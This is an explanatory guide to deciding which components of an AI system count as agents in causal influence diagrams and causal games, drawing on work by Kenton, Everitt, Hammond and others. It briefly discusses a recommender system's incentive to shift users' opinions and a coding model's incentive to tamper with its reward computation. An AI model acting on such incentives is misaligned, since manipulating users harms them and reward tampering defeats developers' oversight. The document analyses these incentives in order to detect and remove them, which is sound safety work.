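# How to decide which parts of an AI system are agents in a causal game diagram

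## What a causal game diagram shows and when a node counts as a decision

A causal game diagram, or game graph, shows a system as a network of variables joined by arrows from cause to effect. The modeller marks some variables as decisions, some as utilities (the quantities that the decisions serve) and the rest as chance variables. Researchers in AI safety use these diagrams to work out, often before the system is trained, what it would have reason to influence, such as a user's opinions or its own reward signal. A diagram with one decision-maker is usually called a causal influence diagram, and one with several is usually called a causal game. Much of the work comes from the Causal Incentives Working Group, whose researchers use causal models to understand agents and their incentives.

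The conclusions depend on which nodes are marked as decisions and utilities, and these marks are easy to get wrong. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) discusses actor–critic systems, a standard design in reinforcement learning (training by reward). The critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and the actor uses those estimates to pick an action. The action changes the state of the environment, which determines the reward. A modeller may reason that the actor only carries out what the critic recommends, and so draw the actor as a chance node, with the critic as the only decision-maker and the accuracy of its estimates as the only utility. In that diagram, the system has no incentive to influence the state or the reward, because neither lies on a path from the critic's decision to its utility. If the modeller instead draws the pair as one agent that picks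 actions for reward, the state and the reward both lie on a path from the agent's decision to its utility, and the system has an incentive to influence both.

The two drawings show the same architecture but lead to opposite safety conclusions. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised the case in 2019 as a reason to doubt this whole kind of analysis. Kenton and colleagues reply that the first drawing is wrong and that an experiment can show it. Their argument uses some technical concepts, most of which can be explained with a small example about a mouse.

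### Nodes, edges and decision rules

The mouse stands in the middle of three squares in a row and chooses to go left or right (D). The floor is icy, so its new position (X) may be on the opposite side from the one it chose. Cheese lies in one of the two outer squares, and U is 1 if the mouse gets it and 0 otherwise. The causal graph is D → X → U.

An arrow means that the second variable depends directly on the first, which is a claim about interventions as well as correlations. An intervention sets a variable from outside. For example, do(X = right) means that somebody lifts the mouse and puts it down in the right-hand square. Modellers represent this by deleting the arrow into X and leaving the rest of the diagram unchanged. The chance of cheese changes because U is downstream of X, but the mouse's choice stays the same. A soft intervention, such as salting the ice, changes the rule by which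 a variable depends on its parents without fixing the variable's value.

By convention decisions are squares, utilities diamonds and chance nodes circles. Formally, what sets the decision apart is a blank. For X the model contains a probability of each position given the choice, and for U a probability of cheese given the position. For D it contains nothing until the agent supplies a decision rule, which is a probability for each option given whatever the agent observes. This mouse observes nothing before it moves, so its rule is just a probability of going right. Once the blank has a rule in it, the whole system has a joint distribution,

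P(d, x, u) = π(d) · P(x | d) · P(u | x),

where π is the decision rule, and the expected utility follows. In the original example the mouse slips a quarter of the time and the cheese is on the right nine times in ten, so a mouse that always goes right finds it in 70% of runs, and no other rule does better.

A utility node is a variable that the agent's decisions optimise as an end in itself. Position, X, matters to the mouse only because cheese may be there, so X is a chance node even though the mouse's actions affect it. "Chance" means only that the modeller does not treat the process behind the variable as choosing; that process may be deterministic.

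Arrows into a decision are called information edges and are usually dotted. An edge W → D means that the agent knows the value of W when it makes decision D, and a missing edge means that it does not. In *Discovering when an agent is present in a system*, a summary for general readers, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) draw a one-step problem with a dotted edge from the initial state to the action, because the agent sees the state before it acts. In *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) use a job-market game, a standard example from economics. A worker who is either hard-working or lazy decides whether to go to university, and a firm's automated hiring system decides whether to offer a job. The hiring system receives the worker's education as an input but not their temperament, so the diagram has an edge to the hiring decision from education and none from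 temperament.

An agent with several decisions has a rule for each, and together these rules form its policy. When there are two agents, the best policy for one usually depends on the other's policy. The usual solution is then a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one for each agent, where no agent gains by changing only its own.

### Rules as variables in their own right

The graph D → X → U doesn't show that D should be drawn as a square, the symbol for a decision. A clockwork mouse that always rolls right would produce the same records as a mouse that chooses to go right, with the same moves, the same slips, and cheese 70% of the time. The diagram can distinguish the two only if it also includes the rules that determine each variable.

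Hammond and colleagues therefore give every variable a second node, its mechanism variable, which represents how the variable depends on its parents. The original variables, now called object-level variables, each take a value in a single run of the system, while a mechanism variable holds over many runs. In the mouse example, X̃ is how slippery the ice is, Ũ is where the cheese tends to lie, and D̃ is the mouse's decision rule. Each mechanism variable has an arrow down to the variable it governs.

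The new information sits in the arrows between mechanisms. Move the cheese to the left as a standing arrangement, and a mouse that knows about it starts going left, so there is an arrow Ũ → D̃. Make the ice so bad that the mouse usually ends up opposite to where it aimed, and its best course is to aim away from the cheese, so there is an arrow X̃ → D̃. The clockwork mouse has neither. (Kenton and colleagues call Ũ → D̃ a terminal edge, the sort that identifies U as a utility and D as a decision.)

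Most causal modelling rules out such arrows because it assumes that mechanisms are independent, so changing one rule does not change the others. This assumption is reasonable for physical processes. Countries differ in altitude, for example, but temperature depends on altitude in the same way in each of them. Hammond and colleagues point out that the assumption fails in games, because a player chooses a rule based on the other rules.

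The modeller also has to assume how a player picks a decision rule. Hammond and colleagues express this assumption as a rationality relation, which lists the decision rules an agent might adopt given all the other mechanisms. These are usually the best responses, but the relation can also describe an agent that accepts a good-enough option or acts at random. The arrows into a decision rule depend on the relation chosen, because the modeller keeps only those that affect which rules the agent might adopt. In the job market, the worker doesn't need to know the firm's payoffs if he already knows its hiring rule, so the modeller removes the arrow from those payoffs to his decision rule. The worker's and firm's decision rules still have arrows to each other, forming a loop that is possible among mechanism arrows but never among object-level arrows.

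### Changes an agent can learn about

An experimenter can move the cheese in two ways. The first is to wait until the mouse has learned its habits and then put the cheese on the left in a single run, in which case the mouse still goes right. The second is to put the cheese on the left in nearly every run from then on, so that the mouse has time to learn the change and starts going left.

Hammond and colleagues call the first a post-policy intervention, since it comes after the agents have chosen their policies, and the second a pre-policy intervention. The analyst changes the game before solving it to answer a pre-policy question, and after solving it to answer a post-policy one. In the diagram, a pre-policy intervention acts on a mechanism variable and a post-policy intervention acts on an object-level one. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with repeated trials in which the mouse learns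 only from earlier episodes. A mechanism intervention then applies to every episode, while an object-level intervention changes a single episode after learning has settled. If the new arrangement puts the cheese on the left nine times in ten, a mouse that keeps to its old rule gets the cheese only 30% of the time, while one that has adapted is back at 70%.

The job market example shows how far the answers can differ when a second agent is involved. In Hammond and colleagues' version, the worker gains 5 from a job and loses 1 by getting a degree if hard-working, or 2 if lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by turning a hard worker away. Suppose that half the applicants are hard-working and the firm hires only graduates. Both types of worker then do better with a degree, so they all get one, and the firm has no reason to change its rule. Suppose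 the universities then close. If the firm's rule is already fixed, its hiring system rejects everyone because no applicant has a degree, and the worker gets 0. If the firm learns of the closure beforehand, it can see that lacking a degree no longer indicates anything about a worker. With these payoffs, it does better to hire everybody than nobody (an average gain of 0.5 against a loss of 0.5), and the worker gets 5.

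In real systems, some agents may see an intervention that others do not. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, object that earlier work treated each intervention as visible either to all the agents or to none. They extend the theory so that each agent chooses its decision rule based on the interventions it can see. This assumption is more realistic for an AI system with several components, since retraining one component on new conditions does not give the others information about the change.

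A designer who changes a single value in a single run and sees a component carry on as before has learned nothing about whether the component is an agent, because the real mouse would have carried on too.

### Agents as systems that would adapt

Kenton and colleagues propose defining an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. They contrast a firm with a rock. The firm sets its price to maximise profit, and would probably set a different one if it knew its customers had become more sensitive to price. The rock happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. It is optimal for reducing the flow of water, but it would be no different if the pipe were wider. Unlike the rock's size, the firm's price is explained by its effects.

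In a series of posts called *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues explain the same idea in terms of reasons. Mr Jones turns on his sprinkler because it makes the grass green. If his lawn were replaced with a type of grass that needs less water, his watering habits would change. They describe this as a feedback loop in which consequences drive behaviour, and the diagram shows it as an arrow from the grass's mechanism to Mr Jones's policy.

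Because the definition uses the word "would", Mr Jones is an agent even if nobody replaces the lawn, as long as he would respond if somebody did. He also only has to respond to changes he knows about. Likewise, a firm that never hears about its customers' new habits is still an agent, even though it will not change its price. Systems such as thermostats and trained policies with frozen weights are harder to classify, because the answer depends on whether the process that made them counts as part of the system.

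The causal definition of an agent resembles some older ones. On the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, a system is an agent if it is useful to understand its behaviour as an attempt to optimise some objective. In the cybernetics of Ross Ashby and Norbert Wiener, an agent's behaviour adapts to achieve an objective. Kenton and colleagues say their definition can be seen as an alternative to these two or an elaboration of them, depending on how one interprets them. Their definition adds an experimental test of whether D̃ changes when X̃ does, whereas the usefulness of a description depends partly on who is giving it. In decision theory and economics, an agent selects a policy to optimise an objective. This is consistent with the causal definition, but it presupposes that the modeller already knows who is deciding and for what, which is in doubt when the system has an actor and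 a critic.

The closest formal alternative is from Laurent Orseau and others, who proposed in 2018 that a system is an agent if an objective function allows a much shorter description of its behaviour. Kenton and colleagues raise two objections. First, when there are only a few possible behaviours, such as one choice between left and right, the description is already about as short as it can be, so the mouse would fail the test even though it plainly adapts. Second, the test depends only on what a system actually does, so it may count the rock as an agent.

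Both points seem right, but the causal definition requires more than a compression measure, which needs only a record of behaviour. To apply the causal definition, somebody must change how the world responds to the system, in a way the system can detect, or at least know enough about how the system was built to predict what it would do after such a change. This is easy for a small simulation but may be difficult for a large deployed system.

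Other proposals fit less closely. Alex Flint defines optimising systems as parts of the universe that move predictably towards a small set of target configurations, but his definition doesn't specify which part of the system is the agent and which is the environment. Richard Ngo's criteria for goal-directedness include self-awareness and planning, so they require much more than a mouse is capable of.

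### The incentive to control a variable

A designer usually wants the finished diagram to show which things the system has reason to influence. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) makes this exact by defining the instrumental control incentive for diagrams with a single decision. An agent has this incentive over a variable if controlling the variable would be useful and the agent is able to control it. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) explains why an earlier definition, which had only the first condition, was too broad. A chess program would always gain if its opponent resigned at once, but this does not shape its play if it has no means of making the opponent resign.

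Formally, let X_d be the value that X would take if the decision were d, and let U(X_d) be the utility that would result if X took that value while the decision's other effects stayed as they were. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, under every optimal policy, some alternative d gives

E[U(X_d) | pa] ≠ E[U | pa],

where pa is what the agent observes when it decides. For the mouse, the optimal choice is right. Give it the position that it would have reached by choosing left, and its chance of cheese falls from 70% to 30%, so it has an instrumental control incentive on its position.

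The diagram alone is often enough to determine whether an incentive is possible. Everitt and colleagues prove that a single-decision diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility. "Admits" means that some choice of probabilities and utilities produces the incentive, so the incentive is impossible without such a path. Even with the path, the system at hand may not have the incentive, and the diagram doesn't show how strong the incentive would be.

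Everitt and colleagues' main example is a recommender system that chooses posts to maximise clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which in turn affect the clicks. Because the opinions lie on the path from posts to clicks, the system may have an incentive to push users towards views that make them click more predictably. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for predicted clicks instead, computed from a separate model of the user's original preferences. Then no path leads from the changed opinions to the reward, so the incentive to influence them disappears. They add that the model must predict what the original user would click, without including the effect of earlier posts.

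*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and others, 2024) distinguishes this kind of incentive, an instrumental control incentive, from an intention. Intention concerns the reasons for which an agent chose its policy, while an instrumental control incentive concerns whether optimal policies would gain or lose from control over the variable through the decision. The paper also shows that the two share graphical criteria, so a badly marked diagram misleads readers about both.

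The path criterion is reliable only if the modeller has correctly identified the decision and utility nodes at the ends of the path. If the modeller marks the recommender as a chance node, there is no decision for a path to start from, so the diagram shows no incentive to influence the user's opinions, regardless of how the system affects them. Choosing the wrong utility node can also hide an incentive. If the modeller puts the utility diamond on the mouse's position, the cheese lies beyond the end of the path, and the analyst wrongly concludes that the mouse has no reason to care about it.

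## Choosing the variables to draw

Somebody has to choose the nodes before a designer can test whether any of them is a decision, and no algorithm makes that choice. Kenton and colleagues say in the abstract of a later version of their paper that their method discovers agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions", and they offer only some modelling advice for choosing the variables. They suggest that a variable should represent something the modeller cares about, either because an agent could use it to influence the world or because it is valuable in itself. In a recommender system, the content the system selects and the user's preferences both qualify.

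### Rules for a usable variable

The modeller must know how to measure a variable and how to set it. An arrow from X to Y is a claim about how setting X affects Y, so it has no definite meaning if different ways of setting X affect Y differently. *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the example of total cholesterol, which is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL. In the example, LDL promotes heart disease and HDL protects against it, so two diets can raise the total by the same amount and have opposite effects on heart disease. "Set cholesterol to this level" is therefore not a single intervention. The post's author has not checked the medicine, but the point doesn't depend on it. "User engagement" in a recommender system has the same problem, since a session can be long because the posts were good or because the exit button was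 hard to find.

*Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective*, another forum post, argues that each way of specifying a variable defines a different causal question, and that the formalism gives no guidance on which to choose. Its example of good practice is John Snow, who went door to door while investigating cholera in 1854 to find out which water company supplied each household. The equivalent for an AI system is to read the code that logs a variable instead of trusting the variable's name.

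The rule about measuring and setting also applies to each variable's mechanism. The ice in the mouse example meets the rule because somebody can estimate how slippery it is by watching many runs, and can change it with salt. A reward function also meets it, because a developer can edit it. The way a user forms opinions is much harder to set, and many safety diagrams contain a node of that kind.

A variable's values must also be exhaustive and mutually exclusive, so that it takes exactly one of them in every run. Different variables must be logically independent, meaning that no value of one rules out a value of another. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual causation and the art of modeling*, give the example of Martha, who says "hello" loudly. If one variable records whether she says "hello" and another records whether she says "hello" loudly, nobody can set the first to "no" and the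 second to "yes". A single variable with the values "silent", "softly" and "loudly" avoids the problem. A designer makes the same mistake by drawing "the assistant sends an email" and "the assistant emails a customer" as separate nodes.

The adaptation test changes one variable while holding the others at fixed values, so the experimenter can't run it if that combination of values is impossible. The rule of logical independence prevents this. Roman Leventov, in a comment on the post by Kenton and colleagues, finds the rule too strict because a reasoner with limited resources may do better with a slightly inconsistent model. That may be true of a model used only for prediction.

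### How the frame changes the labels

Even when every variable obeys these rules, the labels depend on the frame, which is the set of variables the modeller includes. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a blueprint for a thermometer (B), the thermometer a workshop builds from it (T), and whether its reading is correct (C).

A first modeller includes all three, as B → T → C. A designer would draw a different blueprint if they knew that the workshop had started to interpret blueprints by a different convention (a change to T̃), or that people had started to measure temperature on a different scale (a change to C̃). Under the test, B is therefore a decision and C a utility. T is a chance node, because the designer would stop caring about the workshop's conventions if the thermometer no longer affected whether the reading was correct.

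A second modeller leaves out the blueprint and draws T → C. When the scale changes, the workshop makes a different thermometer, so T̃ responds to C̃ and T becomes a decision. A third modeller leaves out the correctness of the reading and draws B → T. The blueprint still responds to the workshop's conventions, but the diagram has no variable downstream of T that could explain why, so T becomes a utility.

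The same thermometer is thus a chance node, a decision or a utility, depending on the frame. Kenton and colleagues deny that this is a contradiction, because T̃ stands for different things in the first two frames. For the first modeller it is the probability of each thermometer given the blueprint, P(t | b). For the second it is the overall probability of each thermometer,

P(t) = Σ_b P(t | b) · P(b),

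which includes the designer's rule for choosing blueprints, P(b). A new temperature scale changes P(b), so it changes the second modeller's T̃ but not the first's. Both labels also make sense in ordinary speech. Somebody did decide to produce this kind of thermometer, and the designer did choose the blueprint in order to get it.

Designers can mislabel variables by leaving others out of the diagram. If they omit a real decision, its children in the diagram receive the decision label, and if they omit a real utility, its parents receive the utility label. For example, suppose a language model writes a database command and a fixed script executes it. If the diagram starts with the script's action, the script looks like a decision-maker, because its actions would change if developers retrained the model for a different purpose. The designer may then put safeguards on the wrong component. Or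 suppose a program computes a coding model's reward from test results. If the diagram stops at the test results, they look like the final goal, and the diagram can't show an incentive to tamper with the program that computes the reward.

A useful precaution is to add a variable upstream of each supposed decision and another downstream of each supposed utility, then check whether the decision and utility labels change. A diagram can also have too few variables to show any agent. Kenton and colleagues' procedure can find a decision only if the diagram includes its utility or some variable on the path from the decision to that utility, so a diagram containing only the blueprint would show no decision.

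Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, go further and argue that whether a system is an agent at all depends on the observer's frame. A frame includes the choice of variables, where the system's boundary lies, what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. They call these choices arbitrary and leave open how to make them. Their argument is philosophical, and they say a formal proof is still to come. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of perspective instead of the system. It proposes looking for a class of information processing that only genuine agents can do.

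Calling the choice of variables "arbitrary" seems too strong. The three thermometer modellers use different labels, but any two would predict the same result for an experiment on variables they share. The first and second, for instance, both expect a new temperature scale to lead to a different thermometer. The modeller chooses the frame, and experiments determine the labels within it. Ordinary causal claims also depend on the choice of variables. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) compares two logically equivalent models of a doorbell, one of which has an extra variable that is true when two others are both true. Adding this variable stops one event from counting as a cause of another. The designer therefore needs to state the frame along with the labels, as an engineer would with any other causal claim.

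### Separating variables from mechanisms

The modeller also has to decide which quantities are object-level variables and which are mechanisms. Kenton and colleagues give an example of a diagram that mixes them. Langlois and Everitt studied agents whose actions a human can override, and drew the agent's policy as an ordinary node with an arrow from the override. The agent sees only the state of the environment when it acts, while its policy adapts to how the overrides generally work. But a reader could take the arrow to mean that the agent sees each override before it acts. To show that the policy adapts to the overrides in general, Kenton and colleagues move it to the mechanism level and draw an arrow to it from the override's mechanism.

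When the same situation repeats, the modeller can derive the division from the object-level variables. Kenton and colleagues do this for a bandit problem, in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses which arm of a slot machine to pull (X) and receives a reward (U).

1. Draw two rounds, X¹ → U¹ and X² → U², and give each variable its mechanism. The algorithm learns from the first round, so the rule for the second choice, X̃², has arrows from both X¹ and U¹.
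2. Marginalise the first round, which means removing X¹ and U¹ by averaging over their values. The route from Ũ¹ through U¹ to X̃² becomes a direct arrow, Ũ¹ → X̃².
3. Merge X̃¹ with X̃² to form X̃, and merge Ũ¹ with Ũ² to form Ũ. To observe X̃ is to observe the second round's rule, while to intervene on it is to set the rule in both rounds.

The result is a single round, X → U, with an arrow Ũ → X̃ between the mechanisms. This arrow is terminal because U has no children, so the procedure labels X a decision and U a utility, as expected.

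A simple algorithm illustrates the averaging in the second step. Suppose arm A pays 70% of the time and arm B pays 30%. The algorithm picks its first arm at random, stays with an arm that pays and switches away from one that doesn't. It chooses A in the second round if it started with A and won, or started with B and lost, so the probability of choosing A is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.7. If the casino swaps the two arms' odds, the probability falls to 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.3. The odds therefore still affect the second choice after the first round is removed from the diagram, and the new arrow represents this effect.

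The derivation also helps explain why mechanisms can form loops even though object-level variables can't. *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?* describes a similar reduction, in which a modeller replaces the full history of a process with the values it settles at. All the arrows in the history run from past to future, but the reduced model can contain loops because it no longer distinguishes earlier times from later ones.

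### Can a real system be divided this way?

Ryan Carey, whose earlier work helped define incentives in these diagrams, questions the division in a comment on the post by Kenton and colleagues. He accepts that the definition of an agent works once somebody has sorted the variables into object-level variables and mechanisms, but says that a physical system doesn't come already sorted. An observer would have to know what counts as a policy, and Carey asks whether a spinal reflex does. The observer would also have to know which of the policy's causes represent the agent's influence on the world. An action can't affect the policy that produced it, so the policy must respond to something earlier, such as a belief about what actions lead to. Carey asks whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen, and how accurate its beliefs about the battle would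 have to be. He doubts that such questions have objectively right answers, and concludes that the definition mainly shows how hard it is to identify agents.

Tom Everitt, one of the paper's authors, agrees that the formalism relies on a division of the variables, and suggests the bandit derivation as a natural way to get one. He counts the reflex as the product of an agentic decision by evolution, which raises the separate question of whether the process that made a system belongs to the agent. On the ant's beliefs, he says he has only half-developed thoughts about "proper agents", whose agency is their own and not just inherited from whatever made them.

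The bandit derivation answers part of Carey's objection. The experimenter doesn't need to find a belief inside the algorithm, only to check whether changing the odds changes the rule. But the derivation starts with object-level variables that somebody has already chosen, and it needs clear rounds with learning between them. Reinforcement learning often has this structure, with many similar episodes and updates between them, but an ant in its only battle does not.

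Leventov disputes the assumption about rounds. He argues that people and other agents that can reflect may change their policy in response to a single event, and that other agents may plan for this. The model would then need arrows from object-level variables to mechanisms, which the finished diagrams don't allow. A modeller can sometimes avoid the problem by choosing shorter rounds, so that the policy changes between rounds. But this changes what counts as the policy, so two modellers who choose different rounds may reach different conclusions about the same system.

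His other main objection is that some mechanisms are impossible to set. Leventov says that if a modeller can only observe a mechanism through its object-level variable, the mechanism is a product of the modeller's imagination and could be anything. This goes too far, since the modeller can learn from a record of many runs how often the mouse slips, even if nobody can change the ice. But the adaptation test also requires knowing how the mouse would behave on different ice, which the modeller can't learn from that record. Everitt says that the work's main value is conceptual clarification, and that whether practical algorithms exist is almost irrelevant to that value. That is a fair defence of the theory, but it doesn't help a designer who wants evidence for a particular arrow. If nobody can change a mechanism, the arrows out of it are assumptions, and the designer should mark them as such.

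Another objection from LessWrong is that an agent that moves may not correspond to any node. In a simulated world like Minecraft, for example, each node might represent one location and its colour, while the agent walks from place to place. The mouse example shows how a better choice of variables can help. A modeller could have drawn one node for each of the three squares, recording whether the mouse is there. These nodes would break the rule of logical independence, since the mouse can't be in two squares at once. The single variable X avoids this problem because it records which of the three squares the mouse is in, and it still tracks the mouse as it moves.

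The post about cholesterol gives a test for such summaries, based on 2017 work by Rubenstein and others. Every intervention on the summary must correspond to something an experimenter can do at the lower level, and all the ways of carrying it out must have the same effects on the rest of the model. According to the post, the variables given to Kenton and colleagues' algorithm should pass this test, with the system's underlying computation as the lower level.

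The test can reject a bad variable, but it doesn't find a good one. Designers can find good variables more easily than someone searching a simulated world for unknown agents, because they built the interfaces through which most components act and usually log what passes through them. They have much less information about the inside of a neural network, where setting a variable such as "the goal the model is pursuing" would require knowing which weights or activations to change.

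### What to record before testing

For each variable, the designer should write down:

- what it measures, at what point in a run, and its full list of possible values;
- how to set it in a single run, and whether different ways of setting it have the same effects;
- whether it is an object-level variable or a mechanism, and where one round ends and the next begins;
- how to change its mechanism for many runs and how the system could learn of the change, or a note that nobody can change it;
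- the nearest cause and the nearest effect that the diagram leaves out.

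## Choosing whether design, training or in-context adaptation counts

The process that made a component, such as design or training, is often the nearest cause that the diagram leaves out. The component may pass or fail the adaptation test depending on whether that process counts as part of the component and how long the experimenter waits for a response.

### Components with and without their makers

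Suppose a thermostat turns a heater on whenever the room is below 20 °C, and someone alters the heater so that it cools the room instead. The thermostat still follows its rule, so at 18 °C it turns the heater on and makes the room colder. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat alone is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the altered heater, they would probably have built a thermostat that turns it on when the room is too warm. The thermostat together with its design process is therefore an agent.

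They reach the same two conclusions about reinforcement learning. The policy alone fails the test because, once training ends and the weights are frozen, it generally behaves as before even if its actions start to have different consequences. The policy and its training process together pass, because retraining in the changed environment would produce a different policy.

The verdicts differ because they concern different mechanism variables. For the thermostat alone, the mechanism is the rule built into the device, which doesn't depend on how the heater works. For the thermostat with its designers, the mechanism is whatever rule they would build for a given heater. Similarly, in the thermometer example, leaving the blueprint out of the diagram made the designer's choices part of the thermometer's mechanism.

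A thermostat changes its output when the temperature changes. In one of Abel and colleagues' frames, any change in output counts as adaptation, while in another the thermostat is a fixed function that always gives the same output for the same input. They cite Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something, so the question is what it adapts to. Under the causal test, a component's rule has to adapt to a change in what the component's actions bring about. But the designer still chooses which process may change the rule, so Abel and colleagues are partly right that the answer depends on the frame.

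Some other definitions make that choice in advance. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) builds on the causal definition but excludes the thermostat and grades other systems by how they adapt. A language model adapts "contextually", because its responses depend on the conversation while its parameters stay the same. Some robotic grippers adapt "parametrically", by updating their parameters after failed grasps. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) requires an agent to generate its policy as it runs. This rules out a Kubernetes operator, a program that manages other software by a fixed policy.

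These definitions work for studying what a running system can do by itself, but they are too narrow for explaining why a frozen recommender pushes users towards certain opinions, because that comes from its training. Kenton and colleagues say that the relevant notion of agency often includes the process that created the system, since simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from it.

### Three trained systems

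One critic of the definition uses three cases to question how it classifies frozen policies. In the first, a policy trained in the mouse's three-square world with the cheese always on the left has learned to always go left. If only the trained network counts, its mechanism D̃ is the constant rule "go left". Moving the cheese to the right doesn't change this rule, so there is no arrow Ũ → D̃ and the move D is a chance node. If training counts, D̃ is the rule that training produces in a given world. Training with the cheese on the right would produce "go right", so the arrow appears. It is also terminal, because neither rule would earn more reward if moves had no effect on the mouse's position, and D is therefore a decision.

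The second policy had the same training but receives the whole grid as input, and has generalised to walk towards the cheese wherever it lies. Under the test, whether this policy is an agent depends on whether training counts, although the critic thinks it should count as one because it goes right when the cheese moves right. Let C be the cheese's location, with arrows to D and U. For the network alone, D̃ is the rule "go to the side where the cheese is". This rule stays the same when the cheese moves, because only its input changes. To change the consequences of the policy's actions, the experimenter could swap the controls so that "left" moves the mouse right. The frozen policy would then walk away from the cheese, just as the thermostat kept cooling a cold room, so D is a chance node if only the network counts. If training counts, D is a decision, because training with swapped controls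 would produce the opposite rule.

The critic's verdict is still wrong if C is left out of the diagram. D̃ then becomes the overall probability of each move, as T̃ did for the thermometer without its blueprint, and this probability changes when the cheese's usual location changes. But to be terminal, the edge must also disappear when the move has no effect. If the experimenter locks the mouse in the middle square, the policy still outputs "right" whenever the cheese is on the right, so D̃ still depends on where the cheese tends to be and the edge is not terminal.

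The third case is a language model with fixed weights that acts in a simulated open world. The experimenter lowers the force of gravity, and the model observes the effects, reasons about them and moves differently. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* (2026) has a useful notation for such systems. It writes the policy as

π_θ(a | o, c),

where a is the action, o is the current observation, θ stands for the weights, and c is the context, which can include stored memories and skills. The designer can define the mechanism in three ways:

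- **The whole function from o and c to a.** The weights determine this function, so lower gravity can't change it. The evidence about gravity is just another input, and the model fails the test, as the cheese-seeking policy did.
- **The rule from o to a, given the context built up so far.** This rule changes as the context changes. For example, reaching a ledge at height h takes a take-off speed of √(2gh), so a model that has adapted to half the gravity should jump about 29% more slowly at the same ledge. The model passes if it also stops adjusting its jumps once it learns that they have no effect.
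- **The rule that training produces.** If developers train the model in this world, training under lower gravity would favour different jumps, so the model and its training process pass together.

Kenton and colleagues' bandit example supports the second option. Like a language model's frozen weights, the bandit algorithm's code never changes. Its choice of arm still counts as a decision because the mechanism is its rule for the second round, averaged over the first. A modeller can average over the opening steps of a language model's run in the same way, so anyone who accepts the bandit algorithm as an agent can't reject a language model merely because its weights are frozen.

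*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) takes a stricter view, arguing that current language-model agents sample from a fixed distribution, even though the context changes their output. It also distinguishes exploring, in which an agent acts and observes the results, from adapting, in which those observations improve some predictive part of the agent. This distinction matters for building agents that investigate their surroundings, but the causal test requires only that the rule respond to changed consequences in the right way, whatever happens inside the model.

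### Proper agents

Tom Everitt's idea of "proper agents" bears on the same choice, though it is half-developed and he doesn't offer a test for it. A proper agent's agency is its own and not just inherited from whatever made it. In his comment on the post by Kenton and colleagues, Everitt counts humans as proper agents because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. A thermostat does not qualify, and he thinks an ant probably wouldn't quite either.

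A system's own agency depends on whether it can make a particular response without being redesigned or retrained. The origin of its ability to adapt can't matter, since evolution gave humans theirs. A language model that adjusts its jumps within a run therefore has at least some agency of its own, even though training gave it that ability.

The modeller can draw the difference as in the thermometer example, by adding the trained weights as a node W with an arrow W → D and treating the training process as W's mechanism. For the policy that always goes left, the training process responds to where the cheese is, so W becomes the decision and D a chance node, like the blueprint and the thermometer respectively. For the language model, the rule for later actions still responds to gravity while the weights stay fixed, so D remains a decision. A proper agent would be a component that is still a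 decision after the modeller draws its maker as a separate node. This definition goes further than Everitt's comment, and it still depends on choosing a mechanism that can change within a run.

MacDermott and colleagues later developed parts of this idea, suggesting mechanism interventions at different timescales to measure how fast a system adapts. A person may respond to cold by putting on a coat, for example, while a species may evolve warmer fur over many generations. They also use Daniel Dennett's four kinds of agent, which adapt by evolution (Darwinian), experience (Skinnerian), planning (Popperian) or learning from others (Gregorian). They think language models are probably Gregorian, because they can learn from people through prompts and from human writing during pre-training. For a designer, though, these are separate processes, because only learning from a prompt can happen after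 deployment without changing the weights.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), which Everitt co-wrote, uses a more formal notion, the policy oracle. For each change σ to the environment, the oracle gives the policy π_σ(d | pa_D) that the agent would use to choose a decision d given its observations pa_D. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines an agent as a map of this kind, from distributions over a diagram's variables to policies, and treats the map as the product of training.

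This map comes closer to a proper agent than a single policy does, because it describes how behaviour varies with the world. But the policy that always goes left also fits the definition, as a map that gives the same policy everywhere. The map also doesn't record how the system arrived at each policy, although the 2024 paper contrasts its oracle with few-shot learning, in which the agent receives data from the new environment. So "proper agent" still seems to lack a formal definition.

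### How well language models adapt in context

A language model can in principle adapt within a run, but in practice it may not notice a change or work out what changed. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on tasks done by typing commands into a computer. For each task, they found an assumption that a successful solution relied on, such as being able to write to a certain folder, and altered the environment to make that assumption false. The goal and grading stayed the same and the tasks remained solvable, but the researchers didn't tell the agents about the change.

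Across 140 pairs of tasks, average success fell from 84.1% on the original tasks to 53.4% on the altered versions. GPT-5.5 fell from 97.0% to 74.5%, and Mistral-Large-3 from 64.5% to 23.6%. Success on the original tasks did not reliably predict adaptation. GPT-5.4-mini did slightly better than Kimi-2.6 on the originals (94.5% against 92.7%) but much worse on the altered versions (61.9% against 74.7%).

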